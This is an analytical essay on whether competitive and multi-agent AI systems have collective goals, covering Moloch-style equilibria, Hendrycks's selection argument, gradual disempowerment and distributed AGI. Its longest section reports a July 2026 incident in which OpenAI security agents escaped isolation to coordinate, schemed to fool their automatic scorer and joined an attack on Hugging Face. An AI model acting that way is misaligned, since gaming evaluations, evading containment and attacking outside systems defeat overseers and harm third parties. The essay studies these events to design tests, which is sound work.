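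In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. Each farm earns $700 a month if they all use filters and nothing if none do. But a farm that switches off its filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so it gains $299 whatever the others do.

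We could say that Moloch wants the farmers to poison the lake. We could also explain the pollution without mentioning a goal. Each farmer earns $299 more a month by polluting, so they all pollute and all end up poorer. This explanation makes every prediction the first one does, and several more. A fine of more than $299 a month would get the farmers to turn on their filters. Someone who bought more than 300 of the farms would also turn on her filters, because each one would save her more than it cost. Closing a single farm would leave the others polluting.

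The two versions predict different things when someone proposes the fine. An agent that wanted a poisoned lake should try to defeat the proposal, or find another way to pollute. If there is only an equilibrium, the farmers should vote for the fine, since it would raise their earnings from nothing to $700. Alexander didn't believe in the agent either. He thought picturing such a system as an agent makes it obvious how little it resembles one.

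The economics blog Nintil objected that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that people are completely selfish, and suggested that assuming 95% selfishness would change the outcome. In the lake example, suppose each farmer values a dollar earned by another farmer at five cents. A filter is then worth $1 + 999 × $0.05, or about $51, to the farmer who pays for it. She would buy it for $40 but not for $300, which would require her to value other farmers' dollars at about 30 cents. A little kindness therefore solves some of these problems but not others. Alexander himself listed things that limit such competition, including spare resources, customers who get what they want, and the ability to make agreements. He worried that technology might weaken the first two.

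In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), whose title Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traced to Alexander's essay, Batu El and James Zou trained language models on the reactions of simulated audiences. In the sales task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Buyers who respond to claims they can't check are enough to explain this result without Moloch. Competition may not be necessary either, since a single seller trained on the same reactions might also learn to exaggerate. To separate the effect of competition from that of claims buyers can't check, an experimenter could train one model with no rivals and another whose audience can look up the facts.

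### Selection among AI systems

An equilibrium describes where competition stops. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, was more concerned with what competition does along the way. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems vary, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and people copy some systems more than others.
2. Companies and armed forces will adopt whichever systems help them beat their rivals.
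3. A system with weaker constraints has more options, so it will generally do better.
4. So systems with weak constraints will spread, even if some developers build better ones.
5. So the most influential AIs will be selfish and have no motivation to cooperate with people.

The first premise restates Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. For the third premise, Hendrycks compared an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The agent told not to get caught may break the law only rarely, but it can take opportunities that the other agent has to pass up.

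*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs has behaved selfishly, whatever it was trying to do. Dawkins's genes are selfish in the same sense. A claim that the AI has selfish motives needs further evidence, because a system that wants only to please its owner could spread for the same reasons.

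The claim that "evolution favours selfish AIs" can also be restated without attributing preferences to evolution. Suppose that breaking a certain rule earns a company an extra £10,000, and that getting caught costs it £200,000. Breaking the rule pays on average if the chance of getting caught is below 5%, so companies that use rule-breaking agents will grow faster and others will copy them. Above 5%, law-abiding agents will spread. This restatement loses nothing, and it shows which number a regulator would have to change. If raising the chance of detection made rule-breaking agents rarer, that would support the plain account. If the agents began to hide their rule-breaking better before anyone had selected or trained them to, we would have a reason to attribute a goal to them.

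Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that the development of AI looks more like domestication. Breeders chose dogs for docility, and people who buy AI systems may likewise choose obedient ones, even in a ruthless market. They agreed that AIs which reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous. Hendrycks had already expected competition to push people into giving up supervision gradually, because checking an AI's work costs money and seldom seems necessary.

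Who is right depends on who suffers from the behaviour. An owner will get rid of a dog that bites her, but perhaps not one that bites trespassers. Similarly, we should expect customers to reject agents that cheat them and to tolerate agents that cheat somebody else, unless the law holds the customers liable. Even if an AI rewrites its code hundreds of times an hour, selection for profit can act only as fast as somebody finds out which version was profitable. This qualifies Hendrycks's claim that millions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime.

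### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require selfish AIs. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things, and that this need will weaken if AI takes over these roles. People will still be able to vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these controls to weaken too, since whoever has economic power can influence politics and culture. Much of the argument concerns what economies, governments and cultures favour or reward.

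A sentence such as "the state will no longer favour its citizens' interests" can be rewritten as a claim about revenue. Suppose a government gets 80% of its income from taxes on work. If a quarter of all workers go on strike, it loses 20% of its income. If AI has reduced the share from work to 10%, the same strike costs it 2.5%, so ministers have less reason to give way. The rewritten version keeps the prediction and makes clear what to measure.

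States that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, which fits the argument, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so existing institutions can matter more than the source of the money.

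Pensioners are a possible counterexample, because they do little paid work and still have a great deal of political influence. They show that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and those workers would also oppose a government that stopped counting pensioners' votes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which almost nobody has the leverage those workers have. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody yet knows how strong it would be. A government could partly test it by changing one incentive at a time, for instance by tying part of its revenue to household incomes and seeing whether its policies shift. If the revenue is what matters, replacing individual ministers should make little difference.

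### The July 2026 incident

The systems discussed so far contain people. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on computer-security tasks. The company had meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The main outside source on their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research.

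The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Because of an oversight, many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. These agents had found the answers by other means but believed that the scorer would examine their methods and fail them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by submitting those answers. An observer who knew only the facts and the agents' goal would have predicted that they would do so and stop. To predict what they actually did, she also needed to know about their false belief. The beliefs von Bülow tried to attribute to Mother Nature were never needed for a prediction in this way. METR also had separate evidence of the agents' belief, since they discussed it at length.

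That evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators couldn't read it all, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the sorting. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it found the following reasons, among others, and an agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
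|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading account. Written reasoning also doesn't always reveal what caused an action. But the agents' behaviour fits the main finding. Groups of them had been working on ways to trick the scorer for more than a day before the attack. One important organiser seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between the company's systems and their tests, although the organiser's record ends soon afterwards.

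### Whose goal it was

One of the investigators wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where a commenter suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task. This explains much of what they did, because about 95% of the attackers were copies of one model, with the same kind of task and the same obstacle, and so could have behaved alike without any collective goal. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July. Two days later, newly started agents created two more, and the founder of the larger one didn't know about the other. No surviving group can have passed on the plan, but the agents may have picked up the habit in training, where OpenAI's agents had been using such boards since May.

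Self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did, because some put their own tasks at risk to run tests for the others. How strongly this suggests that they cared about the others depends on what they thought they were giving up. If a test would end an agent's own attempt but raise the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 300 others, it would add 0.3 passes on average. An agent that valued everyone's success equally would volunteer if its own chance of passing was below 30%, while one that cared only about itself would refuse if it had any chance at all. Many volunteers believed they had already been disqualified and so had little to lose, and the agents who recruited them looked for such candidates. Another agent cancelled a risky test because it thought the danger to its own result outweighed the small benefit to the rest. Most of the sacrifices therefore show a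 preference for helping others when the helper has little to lose.

The case for a group agent rests on how the agents organised themselves. They divided up work, asked one another to hold off, and sometimes heeded objections. One agent wanted to email a stranger to ask for access to some data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected on ethical grounds. The founder of the main board handed its notes to a newer agent that had longer to run. But agents also ignored requests to hold off and overwrote one another's work, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. At least one considered the attack malicious and so refused to take part. This looks more like a crowd with some cooperative habits than like List and Pettit's group agent, which has a settled procedure.

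Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, but by the next day another agent was coordinating many of those that remained. We would expect replacements like this if the group had a goal that didn't depend on particular members. But the accident is a poor test of that, because it stopped many other agents along with the coordinators, and the attack had been producing little of use. In a closed simulation with no real targets, researchers could stop only the coordinators and see whether other agents took over.

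The researchers could also change the incentive by truthfully telling every agent that the scorer wouldn't examine its methods. An agent that wanted only its own pass should then submit its answer and stop. If some stayed to help agents that were still stuck, helping would be part of what they wanted. Finally, the researchers could block messages to some agents. Those with a goal of their own should keep looking for ways to cheat alone, while those that were following the others should return to their task or give up. An agent that first tried to restore contact, even with its own answer ready to submit, would be the best evidence for a collective goal.

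More than 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for some hours joined the attack, and one justified continuing partly by noting that its peers were doing it. A tendency to join whatever most others are doing predicts this as well as an interest in the scorer does, so it also needs to be ruled out. Researchers could test for it by filling the board with a busy but harmless project unrelated to scoring and counting how many agents joined.

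### Abilities spread across many agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that have different skills and are not generally intelligent individually. They called this the patchwork hypothesis and proposed keeping such agents in controlled markets with audits, reputation systems and human oversight.

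A network of agents can have an ability that none of its members has and still have no goal of its own. One agent might collect company accounts, a second extract the figures and a third write a forecast, each because somebody pays for its part. To look for a collective goal, a researcher could remove the agent that extracts the figures. In a fixed chain, the work would stop. In a market, another agent would take over the job if the pay was good enough, so she should also cut off the pay for that job. If the remaining agents then found or trained a replacement at their own expense, "the network wants to produce forecasts" would predict something that couldn't be predicted from the payments. She would still have to check whether the individual agents had each learned to want the forecasts finished, which she could do by moving one of them to a different network and seeing what it worked on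 there.
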